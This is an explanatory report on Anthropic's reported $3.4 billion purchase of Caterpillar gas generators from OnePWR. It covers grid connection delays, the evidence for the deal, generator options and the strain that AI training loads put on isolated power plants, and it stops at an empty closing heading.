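# Anthropic's $3.4 billion purchase of gas generators for its data centers

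## How do AI data centers get their electricity?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. On 8 November 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators. Stan (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, that Anthropic had taken over orders for Caterpillar generators from OnePWR, a firm in San Antonio, Texas.

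Before the generator purchase, Anthropic mostly ran its models in data centers that other companies built. Peter Freed, who directed energy strategy at Meta from 2014 to 2024, told Heatmap in February 2026 that Anthropic either leased data centers directly or bought computing capacity from cloud providers such as Google and Amazon. At that point, there was no public evidence that Anthropic was building its own. Under such arrangements, the landlord or cloud provider is largely responsible for the electricity, so it isn't obvious why Anthropic would buy generators.

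### Power, energy and the size of 1.7 gigawatts

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine produces or uses electricity. One gigawatt equals 1,000 megawatts (MW) or one million kilowatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a generator that puts out one gigawatt for an hour produces one gigawatt-hour. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is 1,000 gigawatt-hours.

The 1.7 GW in the reported deal is nameplate capacity, the most power the generators can produce when all of them run at full output. They will not do that all year. Machines stop for maintenance, break down, or idle when the computers need less. The capacity factor accounts for this: it is the energy a generator produces in a year as a share of what it would produce at full output all year. With 8,760 hours in a year and a capacity factor of 80%, the sum is

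1.7 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.80 ≈ 11,900 gigawatt-hours, or 11.9 TWh.

The 80% is an assumption made for this example and is not part of the reported deal. An average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in homes*. At that rate, 11.9 TWh would cover about 1.1 million homes.

Comparisons with homes need care because writers calculate them differently. Fortune (2026) equated one gigawatt with 750,000 US homes, or 1.3 kilowatts each, which is close to a household's average draw over the year. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) equated 1.2 GW with 313,000 homes at peak load, or 3.8 kilowatts each. By the first method, 1.7 GW comes to nearly 1.3 million homes, and by the second, about 440,000.

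The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. Anthropic's generators, running at 80% of capacity, would produce the equivalent of about 2.5% of the 2025 total. The growth in data centers' electricity use has a larger effect in the United States, where they account for half of the expected rise in demand between 2026 and 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power*.

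### Connecting to the grid

Most data centers draw on the public grid, and most developers prefer it. To get a connection, a developer asks the local utility for a specific number of megawatts at a specific site. Engineers at the utility, and often at the regional grid operator, then study whether existing lines and power plants can handle the extra demand during the hours when the grid is most strained. If they can't, the engineers list the upgrades needed, the parties settle who pays, and construction starts.

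Unlike an ordinary office block, a customer that draws around 100 MW begins to need new substations, rebuilt lines and sometimes new high-voltage corridors, according to Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*. It also joins a queue already full of power plants waiting to connect. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reported that most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large power transformer.

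Estimates of the total wait vary by region:

- Up to seven years for new data centers and other large sites in some parts of the country, according to Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, in *Large Load Reform*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.
- Seven years on average for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, by Electrical Contractor's account.
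- More than eight years in some cases in PJM, the grid that serves much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, by Data Center Frontier's.

The second and third figures come from the trade press and are best treated as rough estimates. A data center takes one to two years to deliver, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), so even half of seven years would be too long for the industry's schedule.

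New power plants also have to wait for grid connections. US projects that began operating in 2025 did so a median of five years after first requesting a connection, Fortune reported from research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory counted about 2,061 GW of generation and storage in the queue, and developers had built only 13% of the capacity that joined it between 2000 and 2020, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). A utility may therefore lack the power lines, the power plants, or both to serve a new data center. Gillett argues that the real problem is power lines, because the country has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it to them.

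Large electricity users in Texas have requested far more power than the grid has ever delivered. By the middle of 2026 they had asked for more than 438 GW, nearly 90% of it for data centers, according to *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. By August the estimate was 474 GW, according to Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026). The most that ERCOT's customers have ever drawn at one time is 91.1 GW, a record that Nexithon Technologies dates to 22 July 2026.

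ERCOT decided to study large users in groups, so that they connect only in amounts and places the transmission lines can support. The first group, Batch Zero, was scheduled to start in July. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to verify data center requests before advancing any of them, according to ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). His order delayed about 300 projects until mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

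Much of this queue will never use any electricity. A request costs far less than a data center, so developers file speculatively. Howland (2026) reported in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* that James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, called the queues overstated "across the country and especially in ERCOT". Burke sells electricity and has no obvious reason to understate demand. Oncor, the Dallas utility, held requests for 293 GW of data centers at the end of September but had put forward only 45 GW of large users for ERCOT's new process, by Nexithon Technologies' count. Freed offered Heatmap a guess that perhaps 10% of the data centers proposed around the country would be fully built. This doesn't help a developer with a real project much, because engineers still have to sort that project from the speculative ones.

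Federal regulators are pushing for faster grid connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave six regional grid operators, which together serve nearly two-thirds of US demand, 60 days to show that their rules let large customers connect quickly without shifting costs onto others. Majkut and colleagues scored each operator on five criteria, found only 6 of the 30 results plausibly sufficient, and expect years of piecemeal change. In the meantime, some data centers can connect sooner by accepting provisional service or agreeing to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

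Anthropic said in its stock market filing of 2 November that access to power can limit data center expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026).

### Generating power on site

The other option is for the data center to have its own power plant. On-site generation, also called behind-the-meter generation, means producing power at the data center and using it there, without sending it through the public grid. "Bring your own power" is a looser industry term for securing a dedicated plant instead of relying only on a utility.

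Some developers use such plants as a bridge, running on their own generators until the grid connection arrives. Others keep both permanently or plan never to connect. Freed told Heatmap that almost all the projects then under way were bridges, and that the ones Freed knew well had enough gas generation to meet their entire expected load. The largest data center to have used on-site power as its main supply as of April 2026, a site in Tennessee, started on more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them back once a 150 MW grid connection came online, according to the IEA.

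When the bridge period ends, the owner has to decide what to do with the generators. Freed described several options. A contractor may truck small engines to the next site. The data center may keep the generators as backup, so that machines that once ran almost all the time run only 20 or 30 hours a year, for testing. Or the local utility may call on them when the grid needs extra supply. The buyer's choice greatly affects the capacity factor, and therefore any estimate of fuel use, cost or emissions.

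Estimates of how much on-site gas capacity is planned for data centers vary widely. The power research firm Halcyon identified 28 GW under development for US data centers, a figure that Majkut and colleagues cite. The IEA counted over 100 GW worldwide, most of it in the United States. *How AI is powered* (2026), from Better Data Center Project, a group critical of the trend, gives the highest figure, 177 GW of planned gas capacity. The IEA tracked 50 GW of these projects by satellite and found that three-quarters of the capacity was still at the pre-construction stage in February 2026. The agency thinks that 15 to 27 GW may actually be powering data centers by 2030. Anthropic's 1.7 GW is substantial compared with that range.

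### Why gas, and what it still needs

Most of these plans use gas for practical reasons. The turbines and piston engines that developers favor start quickly, change their output quickly and fit a lot of power onto a small plot. Developers can also add them in stages as the computers arrive. They run at night and in still weather, which solar panels and wind turbines cannot do without a lot of storage. New small nuclear reactors, which several technology companies have backed, will probably not start operating commercially until around 2030. American gas is also cheap. The IEA used a price of about $4 per million British thermal units (MMBtu, the standard US unit for pricing gas) for the United States, compared with a European average of around $12 in 2025. Some developers add renewables, but Freed told Heatmap that most see them as one more complication in an already complicated project.

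A gas plant needs a pipeline with spare capacity. According to Freed, developers choosing a site are often looking mainly for a large piece of land with gas available, which is why so many projects are near the gas fields of West Texas and Ohio. If the pipeline fails, every gas generator on the site stops at once, including any spares. Developers can guard against that with generators that can also burn liquid fuel stored on site, or with separate diesel generators.

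Permits are another obstacle because the developer needs approval for a power station as well as a data center. Freed expected gas projects to shift toward places with favorable permitting rules and land already zoned for industry.

Data centers also need backup generating capacity. They typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year, but a single gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time, according to the IEA. If a 1 GW data center relied on ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time and failing independently, all ten would be available only about 60% of the time. Three spare turbines would cut the time without full power to roughly 27 hours a year, and it would take six to cut it to under five minutes.

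The IEA's own modeling gives a similar result. Without a grid connection, 1 GW of demand needs roughly 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators, or more. Smaller generators reduce the spare capacity needed, because each failure removes less power. At these ratios, Anthropic's 1.7 GW of generators could support a data center load of about 1.0 to 1.3 GW on their own. Their capacity factor would then be at most 59% to 77%, even if the computers always ran at full load, so the 11.9 TWh calculated above is somewhat high for a plant without a grid connection.

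In addition to spare generators, developers install batteries to absorb rapid swings in an AI data center's power demand. The chips work in step, computing hard and then pausing to exchange data, and IEA analysts describe repeated swings of more than half the rated load within a second. A gas plant can struggle to follow such swings.

The IEA found that on-site gas power typically costs more than grid power. Developers accept the higher cost because they hope to get power sooner. But the agency warned that building a plant may be no faster than waiting for the grid, given long waits for new turbines, slow permits and full pipelines in some regions.

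## What did Anthropic agree to buy, and how is that known?

OnePWR Solutions, the San Antonio firm, ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years before the Financial Times published its report, so probably in late 2024, but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but in late September 2026 it instead agreed to take over the orders and the installation work for $3.4 billion. Stan takes this sequence from the FT's report, which cited one person who knew about the deal.

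Anthropic did not buy OnePWR itself, and none of OnePWR's staff moved to Anthropic. The generators should become available over the next two years, according to Hong's Fortune article, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic斥资34亿美元采购1.7GW燃气发电设备保障数据中心供电* (2026), a Chinese account of the FT's report, adds that the first machines could arrive soon and the rest in stages.

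Stan wrote on 8 November that it was not known where Anthropic would use the generators. They may not all go to one place. The report would be much easier to check if it named a site, because the plant's air permit and pipeline connection would usually leave public records.

Hong wrote that the deal includes engineering and construction "capabilities", while Chang (2026), in *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers*, wrote of engineering and construction "services". "Services" fits better with the report that no staff moved. OnePWR's own engineers, or builders under contract to it, may do the work while Anthropic pays. Under either wording, the $3.4 billion covers more than machines, so dividing the full amount by the generators' capacity would overstate their price per kilowatt.

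### Who is OnePWR?

OnePWR, which some reports spell OnePower, develops power plants for customers that want their own supply. In a press release of 3 February 2026, OnePWR Solutions (2026) called itself a developer specializing in "turnkey behind-the-meter solutions" (on-site plants delivered ready to run). It offered long-term power purchase agreements, under which the developer owns the plant and the customer pays for the electricity, usually at a price the contract sets for many years.

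A month later, Caterpillar (2026) announced a collaboration with OnePWR and Vero3, a company that stores carbon dioxide underground. Caterpillar would provide power equipment and lead the early engineering of systems to capture carbon dioxide from the exhaust. OnePWR would build, own and operate the power plants, and Vero3 would handle the captured carbon dioxide. They expected to launch a first project in 2026, starting with a 500 MW site. The announcement confirms that Caterpillar and OnePWR worked together, but it doesn't mention an existing order for generators.

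Both announcements fit the FT's account that Anthropic first planned to buy power. As late as March 2026, OnePWR was presenting itself as a company that would own plants and sell their output. Such a developer has to pay for the generators and their installation before it sells any electricity. It can borrow against a signed power purchase agreement, but lenders will look closely at the customer, the site and the fuel supply. A small developer with a very large order would therefore plausibly need outside money. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026) also reported that OnePWR needed outside financing, but it was relaying the FT. Neither company announcement mentions a shortage of funds.

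Under a power purchase agreement, OnePWR would have had to finance the plant, get it built and keep it running, and Anthropic would have paid for the electricity. By buying the equipment instead, Anthropic puts up the money itself and has to find a use for the machines even if a data center is late. It can also decide where they go, which a customer buying electricity from someone else's plant usually can't. OnePWR's need for money is the only reason given for the change in the FT's account, as Stan relays it.

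OnePWR's own capacity figures don't match the reported deal. In February, it said it had more than 400 MW of generating equipment in stock and ready to install, and expected more than 800 MW of further deliveries over the next 24 months. That comes to a little over 1.2 GW, about 0.5 GW less than the 1.7 GW the FT reported.

The gap could have several causes. OnePWR wrote "more than" both times, so the actual amounts could be larger. Its 24 months end in February 2028, but the two years in the reports on Anthropic's deal run to about autumn 2028, so some machines could have been due too late for OnePWR to count. OnePWR may also have ordered more after February 2026, or left out capacity already promised to a customer. The 500 MW site in Caterpillar's announcement would make up the difference almost exactly, but that may well be a coincidence, and none of the companies has connected the site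 to Anthropic.

The February release doesn't name the manufacturer either, so it doesn't confirm that the equipment came from Caterpillar. If the 400 MW in stock was part of the sale, though, that would explain how Anthropic could get some of its generators so soon.

### How an order passes to a new buyer

The contract between Anthropic and OnePWR is not public. The following describes how such transfers generally work in the United States, and this one may differ.

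An order for large generators is a contract. The buyer has the right to receive particular machines at a particular time, usually with a warranty, and must pay for them, typically with a deposit when it places the order and installments as the manufacturer builds the equipment. A company that wants to take over the order needs to acquire the buyer's rights, and the manufacturer needs to know who will make the remaining payments.

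One way to do this is assignment, in which the first buyer transfers its rights to the second and the second agrees to take on the remaining payments. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales of goods that nearly every US state has adopted, a buyer can generally do this unless the contract forbids it. But the first buyer stays liable, so the manufacturer can still pursue it if the second doesn't pay. The manufacturer can also ask the second buyer for assurance that it will perform.

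In a novation, all three parties agree to replace the original contract with one between the manufacturer and the new buyer, and the first buyer drops out. If the first buyer is a small company, it would normally prefer this, since it would otherwise remain responsible for a very large bill that it no longer controls. The manufacturer will usually want to check that the new buyer can pay before agreeing.

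If a developer holds its orders in a subsidiary, it can also sell the subsidiary instead of transferring the contract. The manufacturer's customer is then legally the same company under a new owner. Contracts for expensive equipment often require the manufacturer's consent in this case too, through a change-of-control clause. Such a sale would be consistent with the FT's report that Anthropic took over the orders but did not buy OnePWR.

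Either way, the new buyer has to compensate the original buyer for the money already paid. Suppose a developer has ordered $100 million of generators and paid $30 million of that. A new buyer might pay the developer $30 million, plus any premium they agree on, and then pay the manufacturer the remaining $70 million. The developer could reasonably describe this as a $30 million sale or a $100 million one.

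The $3.4 billion is ambiguous in the same way. It could be Anthropic's total cost, including what OnePWR still owed Caterpillar, or only what Anthropic pays OnePWR, with further payments to Caterpillar on top. Stan's wording, that Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for the generators, suggests a total. So does the size of the sum, because OnePWR is unlikely to have paid Caterpillar anything close to $3.4 billion if it needed money to finish the purchase. But nobody has published a breakdown.

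A new buyer also normally takes on the terms that the first buyer negotiated. Those terms can include an option to extend the order and a cap on price increases. Manufacturing Dive described both in an $840 million Caterpillar order by another Texas company, an Austin supplier of power systems and of proppant (the grains that hold cracks in rock open during fracking). The company ordered large gas generators for delivery between 2027 and 2029, and its agreement caps price increases at 8% a year.

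A cap like that still allows the price to rise by nearly 17% over two years. If OnePWR's contract had a similar clause, the final bill could depend on when Caterpillar delivers each machine, whereas if OnePWR had fixed the price in 2024, Anthropic would know the cost of the equipment from the start. The public accounts of the deal don't show which applies.

### One unnamed person and a bank's announcement

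Many outlets reported the deal within two days, but their accounts are based on the FT's report, so they don't independently confirm it. Stan noted that her outlet, The Next Web, had not confirmed the deal independently. Anthropic and OnePWR declined to comment to the FT and did not immediately respond to Bloomberg or, two days later, to Fortune. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, when US securities rules restrict what a company can say and lawyers tend to advise silence.

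Better evidence comes from the seller's side. Piper Sandler, an investment bank, had already published a short notice saying that it advised OnePWR on a $3.4 billion sale to a "frontier AI lab", a company developing the most advanced AI models. Banks publish these notices to advertise their work. This one doesn't name the buyer, but Hong found it and connected it to the FT's report.

The notice and the FT's report agree on the seller, the price and the kind of buyer. A developer of OnePWR's size is very unlikely to have made two separate $3.4 billion sales to AI companies at about the same time. The bank had also worked on the sale, so it was in a position to know about it. The evidence for a sale of this size therefore doesn't come only from the FT's source.

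The notice doesn't name Anthropic. Few companies fit the description "frontier AI lab" and could spend $3.4 billion on power equipment, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI plausibly do. The FT's source identified Anthropic as the buyer. Judging by Hong's description of the notice, the Caterpillar order, the earlier plan to buy electricity and the 1.7 GW figure also come from that source.

The matching price may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If Hong has the date right, the notice was public for more than a month before the FT published. The FT's reporters could have started from the notice and looked for someone who knew the buyer's name. In that case, the $3.4 billion in their article may have come from the bank.

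Hong describes the notice as covering the sale of OnePWR's "power generation platform", which sounds broader than taking over some orders. Bankers use "platform" loosely, and it can mean a whole business or a bundle of equipment, contracts and projects that a buyer can build on. The generator orders, any machines in stock and the arrangements for installing them could form such a bundle.

Piper Sandler handles sales of parts of companies. Its *Premiere, Inc* (2026), a similar notice about another energy client, classed that deal as a "division carve out", the sale of one part of a business while the owner keeps the rest. A sale of that kind would be consistent with both the word "platform" and the FT's statement that Anthropic didn't buy OnePWR. But "platform" could also cover assets that the FT's source didn't mention, such as development sites or gas supply agreements. If Anthropic bought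 any of those, the $3.4 billion paid for more than generators and their installation.

It is also unclear whether the sale is complete. According to Stan, Anthropic "agreed to pay", which describes a signed deal but not necessarily a closed one. Hong's summary of the bank's notice refers to a sale. Piper Sandler's public list of deals, *Investment Banking Transactions*, sometimes calls a pending deal an "announced sale" and a completed one a "sale". But the bank isn't consistent, and Hong was paraphrasing, so the word "sale" doesn't show whether the deal has closed.

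### The date of the sale

The FT's source dated the deal to late September, and Hong says Piper Sandler released its notice then too. But the notice's web address includes the date 1 September 2026. If OnePWR and Anthropic signed that day, the FT's date is wrong by several weeks or refers to a later step, such as the closing.

The date in the address may be a placeholder. Piper Sandler's page for Premiere has a full date, 7 August 2026, in its title and address, but the notice itself shows only "08/26". Someone who knew only the month of a deal might well enter the first day. The bank's list includes a merger dated 1 August 2026, a Saturday, which is an unusual day to announce a merger, but one odd date is weak evidence for this explanation. The bank could also have dated the page to an early stage of the sale and published it weeks later.

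Late September remains the better date because it comes from someone who reportedly knew about the deal. On either date, Anthropic made the agreement before it filed its amended S-1, the registration statement for its share sale, in early November.

### Anthropic's filings

The S-1 could settle whether Anthropic was the buyer, but the parts that Hong reports don't. Anthropic warned investors that generators, turbines, transformers and other electrical equipment can take years to obtain. It also expected more competition for gas and pipeline space as data centers turn to gas power. These warnings would make as much sense from a company that rents its data centers from developers who use gas as from one that has just bought gas generators. None of the passages that Hong quotes mentions OnePWR, Caterpillar or an order for generators.

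The spending totals don't help much either. By Hong's account, Anthropic disclosed about $900.9 billion of committed spending on computing and infrastructure, including purchase commitments and leases. The generators could be part of that, but $3.4 billion is less than 0.4% of the total, far too little to identify. The full price would also be under 5% of the $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September, and some of it may fall due later, as Caterpillar delivers the machines.

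## What are these generators, and how would they run a data center?

No published report on the deal names the generator model or makes clear what type of machine it is. Stan, relaying the FT, called them "large generators", and Hong called them "heavy-duty natural gas generators". The Tom's Hardware headline, *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*, mentions turbines, but the article describes the machines only as gas-fired generators.

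In the turbine trade, "heavy-duty" usually refers to very large machines, some producing several hundred megawatts each. Caterpillar doesn't make those, so Hong probably used the word in its everyday sense.

Caterpillar makes two kinds of machine that fit the reports. It sells reciprocating (piston) engines under its own name and gas turbines through a subsidiary, Solar Turbines. In its March announcement with OnePWR, Caterpillar listed both among the products it could provide. It also planned to supply both to data centers under an agreement with the equipment maker Vertiv, according to *Caterpillar, Vertiv to Develop Energy Optimization Solutions for AI Data Centers* (Cook, 2025).

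### The candidates

A gas engine works much like a car engine. Gas and air burn in its cylinders and push pistons, which turn a crankshaft connected to a generator. In a gas turbine, a compressor forces air into a chamber where gas burns continuously, and the hot exhaust spins the blades that drive both the compressor and the generator. A simple-cycle turbine makes no further electricity from that exhaust.

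The table compares six machines in Caterpillar's range. The heat rate is the fuel energy, in British thermal units (Btu), needed to make one kilowatt-hour of electricity. The efficiency is 3,412, the number of Btu in a kilowatt-hour, divided by the heat rate.

| Machine | Output per unit | Efficiency | Heat rate (Btu/kWh) | Units for 1.7 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G3520K engine | 2.55 MW | 46.0% | 7,420 | 667 |
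| G3520H engine | 2.5 MW | 44% | 7,750 | 680 |
| G3520 Fast Response engine | 3.12 MW (standby) | 39.6% | 8,620 | 545 |
| G20CM34 engine | 9.83 MW | 48.9% | 6,980 | 173 |
| Titan 250 turbine | 23.1 MW | 38.9% | 8,775 | 74 |
| Titan 350 turbine | 38 MW | 40.2% | 8,495 | 45 |

The engine figures come from three Caterpillar documents (*G3520K 2567 kW*, *G3520H* and *Fast, Flexible Power*) and two from its dealers (Cleveland Brothers' *G3520 3120 kW Gas Generator Set* and Barloworld Equipment's *G20CM34*). The turbine figures come from Solar Turbines' *Titan 250* and *Titan 350*. The engines' heat rates, the turbines' efficiencies and the unit counts are calculated from those figures. In round numbers, 1.7 GW would take about 680 engines of 2.5 MW or 170 engines of 10 MW.

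Manufacturers publish their best figures, usually for full load in mild weather. They also normally leave out the heat that water vapor carries off in the exhaust, although American gas customers pay for it. An estimate of fuel cost should therefore use heat rates about 11% higher than the published ones, roughly 8,200 Btu per kilowatt-hour for the G3520K and 9,400 for the Titan 350.

The Fast Response engine's 3.12 MW is a standby rating, which applies to a generator that runs only when the main supply fails. A generator usually has a lower rating for year-round use. If the reported 1.7 GW is a sum of standby ratings, the generators' continuous output would be smaller.

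The engines also differ in how fast they start. The G3520K's series needs 4.5 minutes to reach full load, according to Cat Financial's *Delivering Superior Electrical & Total Efficiency*, and the G20CM34 needs less than 110 seconds. The Fast Response engine can start taking load from cold in under 10 seconds, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Caterpillar introduces fast response natural gas generator*. Caterpillar compares that speed to a diesel generator's. Turbines the size of the Titans typically take several minutes.

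Engines of roughly 2 to 3 MW seem the most likely purchase. Caterpillar has already taken an even larger order for engines of this size, 2 GW of its G3516 engines for a data center campus called Monarch, according to Modern Power Systems' *Caterpillar to supply 2 GW to AIP's Monarch campus*. The 10 MW engine seems less likely. Caterpillar stopped making a 10 MW engine platform in 2022 and was resuming production in August 2026, according to Owens (2026), in *Caterpillar sales surpass $20B as generators for data centers take off*. If that platform is the G20CM34, as its size and type suggest, it was out of production when OnePWR placed its order in about late 2024. Turbines or a mixture of machines remain quite possible.

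### Upkeep

Caterpillar advertises long service intervals and low oil consumption for the G3520H, but its pistons, valves, spark plugs and other parts still wear. Each engine has 20 cylinders, so 680 engines would have 13,600 cylinders. Assuming, for illustration, that each engine ran 7,000 hours a year and needed routine service every 2,000 hours, mechanics would carry out about 2,400 services a year, or six or seven a day.

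The work is routine, though, and each service takes only 2.5 MW out of use. Turbines have fewer wearing parts and typically run for years between overhauls. But an overhaul needs specialists, and the core of the machine often has to go back to a workshop.

Day-to-day operation doesn't need someone beside every engine. Caterpillar describes a plant of G3520H engines in St. George whose main operator sits seven hours away and sees the same screen as someone at the plant would. Repairs still require people on site.

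### How a combined-cycle plant compares

Utilities that want large amounts of steady gas power usually build combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's exhaust to boil water and the steam to drive a second turbine. The best plants turn about 60% of the gas's energy into electricity, a heat rate of about 5,700 Btu per kilowatt-hour when calculated the same way as those in the table. For the same electricity, such a plant would burn about 23% less gas than the G3520K and 33% less than the Titan 350, so its fuel bills and emissions would be lower.

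A combined-cycle plant, however, is a much larger construction project, with boilers, a steam turbine and its own cooling system. It also starts more slowly and relies on a few machines for its output. Anthropic's generators have about 2.2 times the capacity of the 774 MW Potomac Energy Center, a combined-cycle plant in northern Virginia, but the company can bring them into service a few at a time and divide them among several sites.

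The Titan 350's exhaust leaves at 915°F (490°C), hot enough to make steam, so a buyer of turbines could add steam equipment later. Heat from engines or turbines can also run a type of chiller that cools the data center, reducing the electricity it needs. Caterpillar's agreement with Vertiv covers such systems.

### From nameplate capacity to computing load

The table shows how much computing 1.7 GW of generators could support without a grid connection, using either 680 engines of 2.5 MW or 45 Titan 350 turbines. Each row makes one more deduction from the row above.

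| Step | Engines | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 1,700 MW | 1,710 MW |
| After losses on a hot afternoon | 1,649 MW | 1,454 MW |
| After maintenance | 1,567 MW | 1,389 MW |
| After setting aside spares | 1,470 MW | 1,131 MW |
| After cooling and electrical losses | 1,225 MW | 942 MW |

The assumptions are illustrative, not details of Anthropic's plans:

- **Heat.** Engines lose 3% of their output and turbines 15%. Hot air is thinner, so a turbine's compressor takes in less of it. Turbocharged engines hold their output better until their cooling systems reach a limit. A radiator in Barloworld Equipment's *G3520*, for instance, can work in air of up to 110°F (43°C). Solar Turbines' *Gas Turbine Ratings* advises buyers to ask for a rating specific to their site.
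- **Maintenance.** About 5% of the machines are out of service for planned work at any time, which means 34 engines or two turbines.
- **Spares.** Each remaining machine is broken down 3% of the time, and failures are independent. To keep full power 99.999% of the time, the plant then needs 40 spare engines or eight spare turbines.
- **Cooling.** Cooling and electrical losses use one-sixth of the power that reaches the data center, leaving the rest for the computers. The share would be smaller in cool weather.

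The engines have the advantage largely because they are small. Forty spare engines are 6% of those available after maintenance, while eight spare turbines are 19% of the available turbines. An operator would run all the available engines, including the spares, at about 94% of full output, so that the others could pick up the load when one failed.

The engine result is probably too optimistic, because failures are not independent. A fault in a control system, a transformer or the gas supply can stop many engines at once. The IEA's ratios of generators to demand imply a total load of only 1.0 to 1.3 GW, compared with the 1.47 GW calculated here. Splitting the engines among sites would also require more spares, since one site can't borrow from another without a power line between them. With four sites of 170 engines, each site would need about 16 spares, or about 64 in all.

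### Why AI training is hard on generators

The chips that train an AI model compute and pause at the same time, so their power use swings. It can also fall suddenly when the chips stop to save their progress or a fault halts the run.

A swing in one data center's power demand is small compared with everything else connected to a large public grid, but on an isolated plant the generators must absorb all of it. Suppose a site's load drops from 1,000 MW to 500 MW. For a moment the engines still burn enough fuel for the larger load, and the surplus energy speeds up their spinning parts. The frequency of the electricity, which should stay at 60 hertz (cycles per second), rises with their speed.

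The size of the effect depends on the energy stored in the spinning parts. If 1,700 MW of generators were running and stored enough energy to supply their full output for one second, a plausible value for this sort of machine, the frequency would initially rise at

60 Hz × 500 MW ÷ (2 × 1 s × 1,700 MW) ≈ 8.8 Hz per second.

After half a second, the frequency would be more than 4 Hz too high unless the controls had cut the fuel. Protective equipment often disconnects generators at smaller deviations. Repeated swings also twist the shafts back and forth, and if their rhythm matches a shaft's natural vibration, the metal can fatigue and crack.

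Some engines handle sudden changes in load better than others. The international standard ISO 8528-5 classifies generator sets by how far their voltage and frequency may stray when the load changes. Caterpillar's data sheet lists the G3520H in class G1, the least demanding, for specified load steps. Barloworld's G3520 meets the stricter class G2. Neither class is designed for a load that halves every few seconds.

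A battery can respond within milliseconds. In the same example, the generators could hold steady at 750 MW while the battery absorbed 250 MW during each pause and supplied 250 MW during each burst. A two-second pause would add only about 0.14 megawatt-hours to the battery, so smoothing these swings requires high power but very little storage. More storage is useful when generators fail. Covering the loss of ten 2.5 MW engines for the 4.5 minutes that replacements need to start would take about 1.9 megawatt-hours.

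Besides batteries, backup power units inside the data center can shield the computers from voltage swings, heavy flywheels can add spinning mass, and software can keep chips busy during pauses, though this wastes electricity. Monarch's developer plans to pair its Caterpillar engines with batteries, and Caterpillar's March plans with OnePWR also included them. Stan's account of Anthropic's deal lists generators and installation work but no batteries, so Anthropic may have to buy them separately.

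### Reports of damaged turbines

By October 2026, some data center developers were reportedly breaking their own gas turbines. *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*, a Latitude Media newsletter by Catherine Boudreau dated 28 October, relayed stories that more developers were calling power companies and construction contractors for help with mechanical failures. These developers had no operating and maintenance expertise of their own. The stories are second-hand, and Boudreau does not give the number of failures or name any of the callers.

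The newsletter also collects several incidents that other outlets had reported in more detail:

- Turbines cracked at small projects in the United Kingdom and at Colossus, the much larger campus of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, according to Bloomberg. xAI installed Tesla batteries to absorb the power swings.
- The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building, had trouble with backup gas turbines and cooling equipment, according to The Information.
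- The on-site turbine plant at Vantage's VA2 data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, suffered a "critical power failure" in the summer. The site ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours, according to the television station WUSA9.

Latitude Media attributes many such problems to the power swings of AI computing, which could damage even a well-run plant if its designers didn't allow for them. But an experienced team is more likely to ask for the right batteries and controls, and to notice unusual vibration before something breaks.

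People in the industry say there is a shortage of such teams. Sheldon Kimber, who runs Google's power developer Intersect, told Latitude Media that the number of inexperienced teams entering the business, some of which compete with him, was "absolutely absurd". Jon Parella, whose company TerraFlow Energy makes batteries for the grid, saw a need for more mechanics who can maintain gas engines. Investors may be responding to the same shortage. Larson (2026), in *Is the Smart Money Buying Operators Rather Than Megawatts?*, took Kyuden's $126 million purchase of IHI Power as a sign that money was moving toward companies that run plants, although one deal is weak evidence of a trend.

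Anthropic has no public record of running a power plant. The deal reportedly included none of OnePWR's staff, and the published accounts cover installation but not who will run the generators afterward. OnePWR's chief executive, David Coker, had warned in a February release from OnePWR Solutions that "access to equipment alone" doesn't solve the power problem. Coker was selling construction services, but the October reports support his point.

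Anthropic could hire a specialist operator, sign a long-term service contract with a Caterpillar dealer, or have the data center's owner run the generators. Monarch's developer has arranged on-site support from Boyd CAT, a dealer. If the generators Anthropic bought are engines, the reports of cracked turbines apply less directly, and a single breakdown would matter much less. Anthropic would still need batteries and controls that can handle its training runs, and enough mechanics to service several hundred engines.

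## Why take over another company's order instead of placing a new one?

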